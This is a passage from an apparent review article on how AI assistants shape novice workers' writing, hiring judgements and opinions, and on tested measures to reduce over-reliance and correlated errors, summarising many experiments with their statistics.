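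How much a newcomer gains depends on whether the assistant's style is the one the workplace expects. The direct draft in the email experiment might please an American supervisor and offend a Japanese one. Experienced Japanese employees trimmed it a little, but a newcomer who hasn't yet learned the local manners has nothing to judge it by and may take it as a model of how people there write. The style can also lose its value. Yakura and colleagues warn that listeners may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI, which would hurt people who learned such words from an assistant in order to sound professional.

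How much is lost when writing becomes uniform depends on the kind of text. The reader of a leave request mainly wants the dates and the reason, so little is lost if every request sounds the same. The essays about Diwali lost details that were much of what made them worth reading. A sales pitch or a story has to differ from others to succeed.

Sakai and colleagues argue that people gradually adjust their idea of normal politeness to the emails they receive, so the politeness of even routine assistant-written emails could become the standard for people who write without an assistant. Nobody has tested this. Agarwal and colleagues propose that users give the assistant samples of their own writing, so that it follows their style instead of a Western default. That might preserve the differences between experienced writers, but newcomers don't yet have a professional style for it to follow.

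## Hiring and opinions shaped by suggestions

Some suggestions include a judgement about a person or about what is right. A recruiter may see a "recommended" label beside some applicants' names, and a caseworker may get a draft note describing a client as uncooperative. Beginners who follow such suggestions could pick up a view of who suits a job or who deserves help. These views can't be checked against correct answers, but researchers can study them by inventing equally qualified applicants and counting which ones people choose.

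### Shortlists from a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) did this with 528 online volunteers in the United States. For each job, a volunteer had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants for an interview. Four had work histories of similar quality. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him.

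The researchers signalled race through names, such as Jamal or Todd, and through positions in student and heritage groups, such as treasurer of an Asian student association. Half of the 16 jobs were high-status and well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were low-status and poorly paid, such as housekeeper.

Each volunteer made one shortlist without AI and then three with what looked like an AI's recommendations, which the researchers had fixed in advance. One set was balanced, one moderately biased and one strongly biased. The moderately biased set either followed or reversed the preferences of three real language models. The strongly biased set included both applicants from one group and neither from the other.

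Every remaining shortlist had three applicants, one or two of whom were white. The table shows how often the AI and the volunteers favoured the white applicants.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: volunteers | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
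| Strong bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Strong bias towards the others | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

The figure of 90% doesn't mean that white applicants got 90% of the interviews, since a shortlist that favoured them still had one place for someone else. If p is the share of shortlists with two white applicants, then:

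chance of an interview for each white applicant = (1 + p) / 2

chance for each of the others = (2 − p) / 2

Without AI, each of the four applicants for a high-status job had about a 75% chance of being selected. When the AI strongly favoured white applicants, their chance rose to 95% and the others' fell to 55%.

A simple model gives a rough idea of adherence. Suppose that a share a of volunteers follow the AI and the rest choose as they would have done alone. For the high-status jobs:

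strong bias towards white applicants: 0.904 = a + (1 − a) × 0.493, so a ≈ 0.81

strong bias towards the others: 0.093 = (1 − a) × 0.493, so a ≈ 0.81

About four in five volunteers therefore seem to have followed the AI, whichever group it favored. In Allan and colleagues' experiments with photographs of strangers, by contrast, advice was more persuasive when it agreed with a stereotype.

The AI probably had more influence because the applicants were equally qualified. Someone with four minutes and four similar applicants has to break a tie, and following a recommendation is an easy way to do it. People might resist more if the AI passed over a clearly better applicant. Bias is also hardest to spot in ties. Each of these shortlists has three qualified people on it, so a manager would have to compare many shortlists to see the pattern.

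The volunteers didn't need to share the AI's bias to act on it. Their stated beliefs about race and status didn't predict their choices, and neither did their scores on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person pairs racial groups with words for high or low status. Doubts about the AI only partly protected them. When the AI strongly favoured non-white applicants for high-status jobs, even volunteers who called its recommendations poor chose mostly white shortlists about 45 percentage points less often than without AI.

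Employers use similar association tests in training on unconscious bias, so the researchers had some volunteers take theirs before choosing applicants and others afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, taking the test first can increase the selection of applicants who don't fit a job's stereotype by 13%. The evidence is weak. The order of the tasks changed how job status affected choices overall (p = 0.006), but no direct comparison between particular groups was significant. The result also combines shortlists made with and without biased advice, so it doesn't show that the test helped people resist the AI. Volunteers who took the test first may also have chosen differently because they guessed what the study was about from the way the test pairs race with status.

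The experiment measured whether people followed the AI's suggestions, but not whether the suggestions still influenced them once the AI was gone, because they always made the shortlist without AI first. Having them make another shortlist without AI at the end would have tested this.

Professional recruiters may correct an AI more than these volunteers did. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scores recruiters' shortlists for gender balance, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the candidates recruiters picked from them scored 0.791. Candidates that recruiters found by hand, skipping the recommendations, scored 0.813. Searches that recruiters ran after looking through the recommendations gave the fairest results, perhaps because the recruiters were making up for an imbalance they had noticed. However, if recruiters chose when to skip the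 recommendations, the scores may also reflect differences between the jobs.

### Telling people what to do or describing the case

The wording of biased advice can change how far people follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to respond to eight fictional crisis hotline calls, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each call described him as Black or white and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

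Some participants worked without AI. Others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for Black or Muslim men. The researchers created the bias by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

The advice was either prescriptive, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help", or descriptive, which only flagged some calls for "risk of violence". The table gives the odds of calling the police for Black men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the call didn't mention. A figure of 1 means equal treatment.

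| Advice | Clinicians: Black men | Clinicians: Muslim men | Non-experts: Black men | Non-experts: Muslim men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased and prescriptive | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased and descriptive | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the figures in the middle row differ significantly from 1. At an odds ratio of 1.54, clinicians who sent the police to 40 of every 100 white men would send them to about 51 of every 100 Black men in the same situation. The clinicians' figures are close to the non-experts', so clinical experience gave no clear protection. The participants may have had some bias of their own that went undetected, because the calls stated race and religion openly, which could have put people on their guard.

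The flag implied almost the same action as the prescriptive advice, because the instructions linked violence to calling the police, but people followed it much less. When the biased model's advice was to call the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as without that advice. A flag from the same model made no significant difference (odds ratio 0.87). For non-experts, the odds ratios were 3.82 for the advice and 0.99 for the flag.

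These gaps in adherence are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence that descriptive advice made decisions fairer is more mixed. A rough comparison of the confidence intervals suggests that the improvement for Muslim men was real in both groups, but the improvement for Black men could be due to chance.

People also followed the unbiased model's advice less when it was descriptive. Its instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while its flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Among non-experts, the effect fell from 2.87 to a statistically insignificant 1.18. Adam and colleagues think that flags gave clinicians enough freedom to use their own judgement, and clinicians did seem to follow the unbiased flags more than the biased ones. Non-experts mostly ignored both, so flags may protect them from bad advice mainly by having little influence on them.

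A description can influence people more when it becomes part of what they write. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people compare John and Jennifer, two applicants for a financial analyst job whose résumés were equally strong. Participants wrote an evaluation of each applicant with an autocomplete tool, which suggested neutral phrases about John. For Jennifer, it suggested phrases about competence ("confident in financial analysis") to some participants, phrases about warmth ("makes others feel included") to others, and neutral phrases to the rest.

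None of the suggested phrases were about whom to hire, and participants could ignore all of them. Participants accepted 73% of the suggestions about Jennifer, and the accepted text made up 39% of the words in her evaluations. Participants who were offered phrases about competence rated her as less warm and less friendly than did those who were offered neutral phrases. Fewer of them also named her as the person they would enjoy working with (126 compared with 149, in groups of similar size). The choice of whom to hire didn't differ significantly between the groups.

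The paper also reports that phrases about competence eliminated the salary gap between the two applicants. People offered Jennifer $984 less than John with neutral phrases, a statistically significant gap, and $356 less with phrases about competence, which was not significant. But the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. The gap was also smaller with phrases about warmth ($671) than with neutral ones, although the researchers expected phrases about warmth to hurt Jennifer.

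Participants could still see the evaluations they had written while they rated the applicants, so their ratings may reflect those notes more than a changed impression. In an office, such notes stay in the file, and a colleague who has never used the assistant may later judge an applicant by phrases the assistant suggested.

### Writing assistants that take sides

People can write something they don't believe, so a study of opinions has to separate the view in the text from the view the writer holds afterwards. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an autocomplete tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers had given hidden instructions to argue either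 that social media is good or that it is bad.

People who wrote a post alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those who wrote with an assistant that favored one side were about twice as likely to argue that side (d = 0.5). Convenience explains part of this, because the people who wrote fastest shifted most. But those who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted about half as much as the fastest writers. Most people with an assistant also did much of the writing themselves. On average, 63% of their sentences contained nothing from the assistant, and 11.5% came entirely from it.

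Measured by effect size, people's own views changed about two-fifths as much as the views they expressed in writing. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant had praised social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written without an assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19).

The survey resembles a removal test, but people answered it within minutes of writing their posts and may have wanted their answers to match what they had written.

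The survey also asked people what they had thought before the task. People were randomly assigned an assistant, so the groups should have started with similar opinions. Yet people remembered their earlier opinions as closer to the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. Jakesch and colleagues mention this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions. It also suggests one reason people may not notice that they have changed their minds.

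*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the two experiments in a larger study, which several of the same researchers published in Science Advances in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. Afterwards, the assistant's users were nearly half a point closer on a five-point scale to the position it suggested than people who had written alone.

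About 30% of the users in the 2026 study accepted none of the suggested words, but their views shifted too. In the 2023 study, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the users who accepted none in 2026 may well have started out further from its position. If so, comparing them with everyone who wrote alone would understate how far their views moved.

Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their views shifted less. New information therefore doesn't explain the whole effect.

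For the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, so they did not have to rely on people's memory of their earlier views. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. Telling people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, made no difference ("nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*).

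In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot openly argued against people's misconceptions. It persuaded them less if they had first read that it was politically biased, so they kept more of their false beliefs. People may find it easier to discount an opponent's arguments than words suggested for their own essay.

### How a judgement goes unnoticed

Few people noticed that the writing assistants' suggestions favored one side. In the 2023 study, only 10% of those who held the opinion the assistant promoted disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of the assistant's users in the 2026 study also found it balanced.

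One reason is that each suggestion can be reasonable by itself. Suppose an assistant drafts a note for a new caseworker about a client who has missed three appointments. The client works night shifts, and the office offers appointments only in the morning. The draft could mislead without containing a false statement:

- It could put the option to cut the client's benefits first and a change of appointment time second, so that the caseworker begins by asking whether a cut is justified.
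- It could list the three missed appointments as reasons for a cut and give no reasons against one.
- It could leave out the night shifts, in which case the caseworker may never think to ask about them.

A caseworker who checked every fact in the draft would find no errors. An experienced colleague might ask why the client hadn't come, but a newcomer may not yet know that caseworkers normally ask this.

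In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this kind of influence works while people write. They interviewed 19 people who had just used an opinionated assistant, replaying each person's session on screen, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions appeared about two seconds after a writer paused, often before the writer had finished thinking of points to make. Writers then switched to deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion, and many developed its idea. They felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

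The logs fit these accounts. Topics in the suggestions people saw were more likely to appear in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text people had accepted directly. Part of this link could run the other way, because an autocomplete tool continues what a writer has begun. But the link may explain how the assistant could influence people who accepted none of its words, since they could still have written about its topics in their own words.

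A suggestion can also present a contested judgement as a fact. When a participant in the 2026 study began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant continued that it should be illegal "because it violates the Eighth Amendment", the part of the US Constitution that bans cruel and unusual punishment. Many opponents of the death penalty believe this, but the US Supreme Court has not accepted it as a general rule. A writer who doesn't know that could mistake the opinion for settled law.

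People may feel that an AI expresses their opinion better than they do. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI's version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph. The AI may have found words for a view some of them already held. Others may have adopted a slightly different view because it was better expressed, and the figures don't show how often each happened.

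Dolan's article gives three possible explanations of why writing changes opinions. People may adjust their view to avoid contradicting what they have written, or infer their view from the text, as they might infer a stranger's. The assistant's arguments may also come to mind more easily afterwards. If the last explanation is right, the effect might fade as people forget the arguments, whereas people who have come to see a view as their own might keep it longer. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

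### From one session to a working life

None of these studies followed new recruiters, managers or caseworkers over time. Participants chose applicants, answered calls or wrote essays in a single session, and researchers measured any change in their opinions at the end. Even in the 2026 study, the weeks between surveys came before the writing. The idea that workers adopt an assistant's values long term is therefore an inference from short experiments. The same limit applies to the evidence on generated portraits of financial managers and, for style norms, to the email experiment by Sakai and colleagues.

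Assistants may have less influence at work than in these experiments. The researchers deliberately made their assistants one-sided, while an ordinary assistant may lean different ways on different questions. Employees also have colleagues who disagree with them, written policies and, in hiring, laws against discrimination. But a recruiter may see an assistant's recommendations every day for years, and any shift in their judgment could grow with repetition, as it did over a few blocks of trials in the moving-dots experiment.

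An employer might also want some of this influence. Firms already teach new staff what to value in an applicant, and an assistant that offset a common stereotype could make hiring fairer. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, recommendations that went against stereotypes about race and status changed people's choices as much as recommendations that matched them. But if an assistant only labels applicants as recommended, a trainee may have no reasoning to question, whereas they could ask a manager to defend a preference.

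Experience may do little to correct a bad preference in hiring. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiment saw how every patient fared and still misjudged the drug. Recruiters see less, because they can watch how their hires perform but rarely find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

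## Measures tested to protect learners

An employer can try to stop novices from accepting an assistant's wrong suggestions, or from repeating the errors they have accepted when they later work without it. Most experiments have tested only acceptance, because participants still had the assistant when the experiment ended. The tissue experiments also tested whether warnings reduced later repetition of the errors. The warnings may have helped, but the evidence is uncertain. Practising alone first did not stop people from following the assistant's errors.

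### Making people think before they accept

If an assistant explains its advice, learners might spot a bad suggestion by its poor explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrates and flavour. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one.

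The explanations gave little protection. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its suggestion and explanation straight away picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people working without AI. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped at all.

The researchers also tried three designs that gave people a chance to think before seeing the AI's advice. People had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. When the AI suggested a wrong ingredient, people chose it 48% of the time with these designs, instead of 64%. They chose the right one 27% of the time, still far below the 49% that people managed without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may work no better than waiting.

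Asking for a written reason slows people down too. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions, four designed to be sound and four designed to be flawed. One flawed suggestion offered an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references. The others recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results, or proposed a structure that didn't suit the document.

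In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion separately, and another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision. Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for those who didn't. They accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% for the other group, a difference that may be due to chance.

Another 62 students used something closer to the "apply all" option in commercial tools. They could accept all eight suggestions, reject all of them or accept some, but a configuration error kept anyone who chose "some" from selecting more than one, so the researchers could use only the students' first choice. In this group, 32% accepted everything, compared with 31% of students who judged each suggestion separately without giving reasons. Extra clicks alone apparently don't make people more careful. Among the students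 who had to give reasons, 16% accepted everything, but the difference between 31% and 16% was not statistically significant (p = 0.068).

Writing reasons also took longer. Among students who didn't accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without. The benefit may have come from the extra time, or from the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt, rather than the reasoning itself.

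Many of the reasons explained little, such as "worth adding". Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 rejected it solely because it contradicted their hypothesis or seemed irrelevant to it, and some appeared to think a proposal should leave out opposing evidence. These students avoided the assistant's error, but the same reasoning could lead them to reject good advice later.

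### People who keep copying a faulty assistant

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot for help. The researchers had secretly set it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

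In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, with 359 people, those without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with a chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and adopted 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

The chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it were more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77% compared with 65%). They may not have known how unreliable it was, because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

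In a later experiment with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They adopted 58% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 80% for people without the bonus and feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The chatbot was also still available at the end, so the experiment doesn't show how participants would do after losing access to it.

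Letting people see an assistant fail may also protect them less than hoped. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. At the success rates people had seen, a chance to use the tool would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by only 6 cents, while the tool's value fell by about 20. The bids also measure only how much people wanted to use the tool, not whether they could spot a bad diagram.

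### The cost of rejecting good advice

A measure that makes people reject bad suggestions can also make them reject good ones. The designs in *To Trust or to Think* appear to have had no overall cost, since people picked the right ingredient in 57% of all meals, compared with 56% when they saw the advice straight away. A rough calculation shows what happened on the three-quarters of meals where the AI was right:

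accuracy where the AI was right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy where it was wrong) / 0.75

advice shown straight away: (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 ≈ 72%

time to think first: (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 ≈ 67%

So people gained 19 points where the AI was wrong and lost about five where it was right. The loss is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, though, whether the designs are worth using depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If w is the share of wrong suggestions, the gains and losses balance when:

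19w = 5(1 − w), so w ≈ 21%

If the assistant were wrong 5% of the time, the same effects would lower overall accuracy by about four points. A novice might accept lower accuracy in order to learn more, but the experiment didn't test learning.

Written reasons seem to avoid this problem, because the students who gave them rejected more of the flawed suggestions but no more of the sound ones. But half of the suggestions in that experiment were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. Students who find almost nothing wrong might soon start writing "worth adding" as their reason every time.

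Supervision is a more familiar way to encourage care, but in one field experiment it made people's work worse. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 American freelancers on the job platform Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into categories such as "bear" and "bicycle". After choosing a category, the workers saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and they could switch to it. A human resources specialist later scored the workers to help decide who would get a second job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while the rest knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

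Workers whose switching was visible switched on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% among those whose switching was private. Their accuracy was also lower, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. That works out to about 63 correct answers lost for every 100 switches people gave up (2.7/4.3).

The workers had not become more selective. Almog simulated the private group ignoring a random 14% of the recommendations it had followed. In the simulation, the group's gain from the AI was 20.4 points, almost the same as the visible group's gain of 20.3.

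There was also no sign that working more independently taught people anything. Workers in the visible group spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's, but those answers were no more accurate than the private group's. Almog didn't run a proper removal test, which might have shown a difference.

Workers feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgement. When Almog let them choose a strength to highlight in their public feedback, 26% of those who expected the feedback to disclose their AI use chose confidence in their judgement, compared with 12% of the others. Their fear had some basis, because when they later rated other workers, they penalised three extra switches to the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, although only accuracy affected their pay.

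Novices probably have even more reason to worry about looking unsure, and they lose more by rejecting good advice if their own answers are worse. In Almog's experiment, people's first answers were right only about 55% of the time, so they were usually better off following the AI.

### Telling writers about an AI's values

Writing suggestions often have no right answer, so people who use fewer of them aren't clearly worse off. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, tested a way to make people rely less on a writing assistant's defaults. They recruited 149 people for an adapted version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment with Indian and American writers. To give the assistant a set of values, they asked GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, including how important family, work and religion are, and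 showed its answers to some of the writers as bar charts.

The AI's words made up 36% of the average text among people who did not see the AI's values, and 24% among people who saw them before writing. The essays of those who saw the values were also less alike (average similarity 0.46, compared with 0.53). Two more groups first answered the 15 questions about themselves. One then saw only the AI's answers, and the other saw them next to their own. Neither used significantly less AI text than the group that did not see the values, and their essays were, if anything, more alike (0.58 and 0.60).

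The paper's abstract reports that seeing the AI's values reduced the share of AI text by an average of 20%, but the evidence is weak. Only one group's reduction was significant, and that group also differed from the comparison group in answering the 15 questions after writing instead of before. People who answered the questions first and then saw the AI's values make a fairer comparison, and their reduction could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's two essays as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

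Most of the assistant's suggestions were neutral on the values in the charts, so writers probably weren't picking out the suggestions that clashed with their own values. They may just have expressed more of themselves in the text. Gao and colleagues did not test how people later wrote without the assistant or whether their values had changed. In the experiments with opinionated writing assistants, telling people about the bias did not stop their views from shifting.

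### What people learn for later

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) found that getting people to use advice well does not necessarily teach them anything. Participants saw two meals and answered questions about nutrition, such as which meal contained more fat. Each fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. People answered the first without help, the second with some kind of help, and the third without help. The third question works like a removal test, but the AI was always right, so it measures whether people acquired knowledge and not whether they kept an error.

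Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

improvement = (later accuracy − first accuracy) / (1 − first accuracy)

A person who starts at 50% and reaches 75% therefore scores 0.5. People who get worse have a negative score, calculated slightly differently. The table gives the average improvement with each kind of help and on the later question, answered without help.

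| Kind of help | With help | Later, without help |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, 251 people** | | |
| AI's recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Told only whether their answer was right | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Told whether it was right, with an explanation | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| **Second experiment, 268 people** | | |
| Own answer, then AI's recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Told only whether their answer was right | 0.11 | 0.16 |
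| Told whether it was right, with an explanation | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The AI's advice helped people most with the question at hand, but it taught them no more than being told whether they were right, even when they decided on an answer before seeing the advice. People learned most when they answered by themselves and then received both the result and an explanation.

The AI had given the same explanations in the first experiment, so their wording can't account for the difference. One possible reason is that people who got feedback knew whether they had been wrong, while those with the AI had only advice from a system they knew could make mistakes.

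A third experiment left out the recommendation, so people had to work out the answer from the explanation alone. Gajos and Mamykina took the idea from research on navigation aids. In one study, people who saw their position on a map without arrows showing where to turn found their way just as well as people with arrows, and learned more about the route and its surroundings. Trattner (2026) reports in *Verification Learning Theory* that people did learn from the AI's explanations when it gave no recommendation.

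Explanations may also work better when they address a likely mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations that contrast the right answer with a misconception people probably hold. Trattner reports that these explanations improved the decisions people later made without the AI.

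Another measure is to have the assistant give hints instead of answers. Trattner describes a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints largely avoided this. These results fit the better quiz scores of the Trio developers who asked only conceptual questions, and they are stronger evidence because the students did not choose which version they got.

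### Verification Learning Theory

Trattner offers a theory of why some kinds of help teach so little, which concerns how people remember a rule more than how they remember a particular right answer. Suppose the only evidence that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise is a trial with trained athletes, and an assistant correctly says that this evidence is insufficient. A person who copies the verdict may remember the answer for that drink, while one who asks whether the trial studied the kind of people the claim is about practises a rule that applies to many other claims.

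In the theory, a check is an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence. Some tasks can't be completed without one, such as choosing which change to the trial would alter the verdict. If people can just copy the assistant, they check less often the more reliable they think it is:

perceived reliability = (k × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) / (k + all verdicts seen)

Here k is the weight a person gives the stated reliability, measured in verdicts. Suppose people are told that an assistant is right 80% of the time, and k is 10. After seeing 24 correct verdicts in a row, they will believe it is 94% reliable ((8 + 24)/34) and check less. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" gives no figure, and Trattner expects its effect to be small and to fade in the same way.

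After each claim, the learner reads a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant. Trattner assumes that a check strengthens the learner's memory of the rule even if the learner gets the answer wrong, and that reading the explanation without checking adds much less. The memory fades between uses, but it lasts longer when checks are spread over several sessions than when the same number are done in one.

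People may learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one that sometimes errs, because they stop checking it. Telling people about errors should help only when they could otherwise copy the answer, and should add nothing when the task already forces them to check.

Trattner has tested the theory only in computer simulations, not on people, using 1,000 different sets of assumptions about how people learn and forget. Compared with an always-right assistant whose verdicts simulated learners could copy, a task that required checking raised their accuracy 90 days later by a median of 5.8 percentage points. An assistant that sometimes erred raised it by 3.6 points when learners were told that it did, and stating an error rate when the assistant made no errors raised it by 2.4 points. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and, as Trattner says, are not evidence that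 people learn this way.

The evidence is mixed. People learned from explanations that left them to work out the answer, as the theory predicts. But Shaw and Nave's participants kept copying more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers even when feedback exposed its errors. Trattner accepts that this part of the theory is wrong if people rate an assistant as less reliable and still don't check it.

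Checking takes knowledge, as Kubsch also argues. Someone who has never learned that a result in athletes may not apply to other people won't think to ask who took part in the trial, however much they distrust the assistant. Beginners also learn well from studying worked examples, which would make checking less important for them than it is in the model. In Trattner's setting, the explanation after every claim supplies the missing knowledge, but at work there may be none. The theory does not cover practice without correct feedback, so it hardly applies to the people in the tissue task, who never learned which of their answers were wrong.

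Tao and colleagues raise a similar concern about requiring written reasons. The students who recognised the invented theory relied partly on what they already knew about learning, so the requirement might help well-prepared students most and widen the gap between them and the rest. The researchers couldn't test this because the activity was anonymous. A novice who becomes more suspicious without knowing what to look for may be like Almog's workers, who rejected more of the AI's advice but got no better at recognising bad advice.

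## From one learner to a whole workforce

Suppose each of 100 laboratory workers misjudges 10% of tissue samples. If they misjudge different samples, about 90 of them would judge any given sample correctly, so a second opinion would usually catch a mistake. If they all learned the same false rule from one assistant, they would all misjudge the same tenth of the samples, and a worker giving a second opinion would repeat the mistake.

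Either way, 10% of patients get a wrong result as long as each worker judges samples alone. Sharing an error does extra harm when people rely on one another to catch mistakes, or when one office wrongly turns someone away and the next office they try makes the same error.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

The share of workers who are wrong varies from case to case, and it varies more if they err together:

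variance of the share = p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here p is the probability that a worker gets a case wrong, n is the number of workers, and ρ is the correlation between two workers' errors. The correlation is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same cases. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. For 100 workers with an error rate of 10%:

correlation of 0: √(0.0009 × 1) = 3 percentage points

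correlation of 0.5: √(0.0009 × 50.5) ≈ 21 percentage points

If workers' errors are independent, the number of workers who are wrong about a case is rarely below 4 or above 16. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, then in most cases hardly anyone is wrong, but in a few cases a large part of the workforce is wrong at once. The share of workers who are wrong then varies as much as it would with only two independent workers (100/50.5 ≈ 2).

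Shared errors also weaken review. Suppose three workers judge each sample and the majority decides:

independent errors: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% wrong

fully shared errors: 10% wrong

If the three follow a shared rule on half of the samples and judge independently on the rest, the majority is wrong 6.4% of the time.

People who have never used AI also make some of the same errors as each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Even at 0.2, the combined forecast of 100 people is only about as accurate as that of five people whose errors are independent.

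People who learn from the same teacher don't always share more errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analyses a large forecasting project that assigned training at random. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But teammates who could see one another's forecasts were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people from different teams. People may not have joined teams at random, so something other than the visible forecasts may explain the difference. An assistant that shows everyone its answer to each case is more like the visible forecasts than the training.

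### Trainees who learned from the same AI

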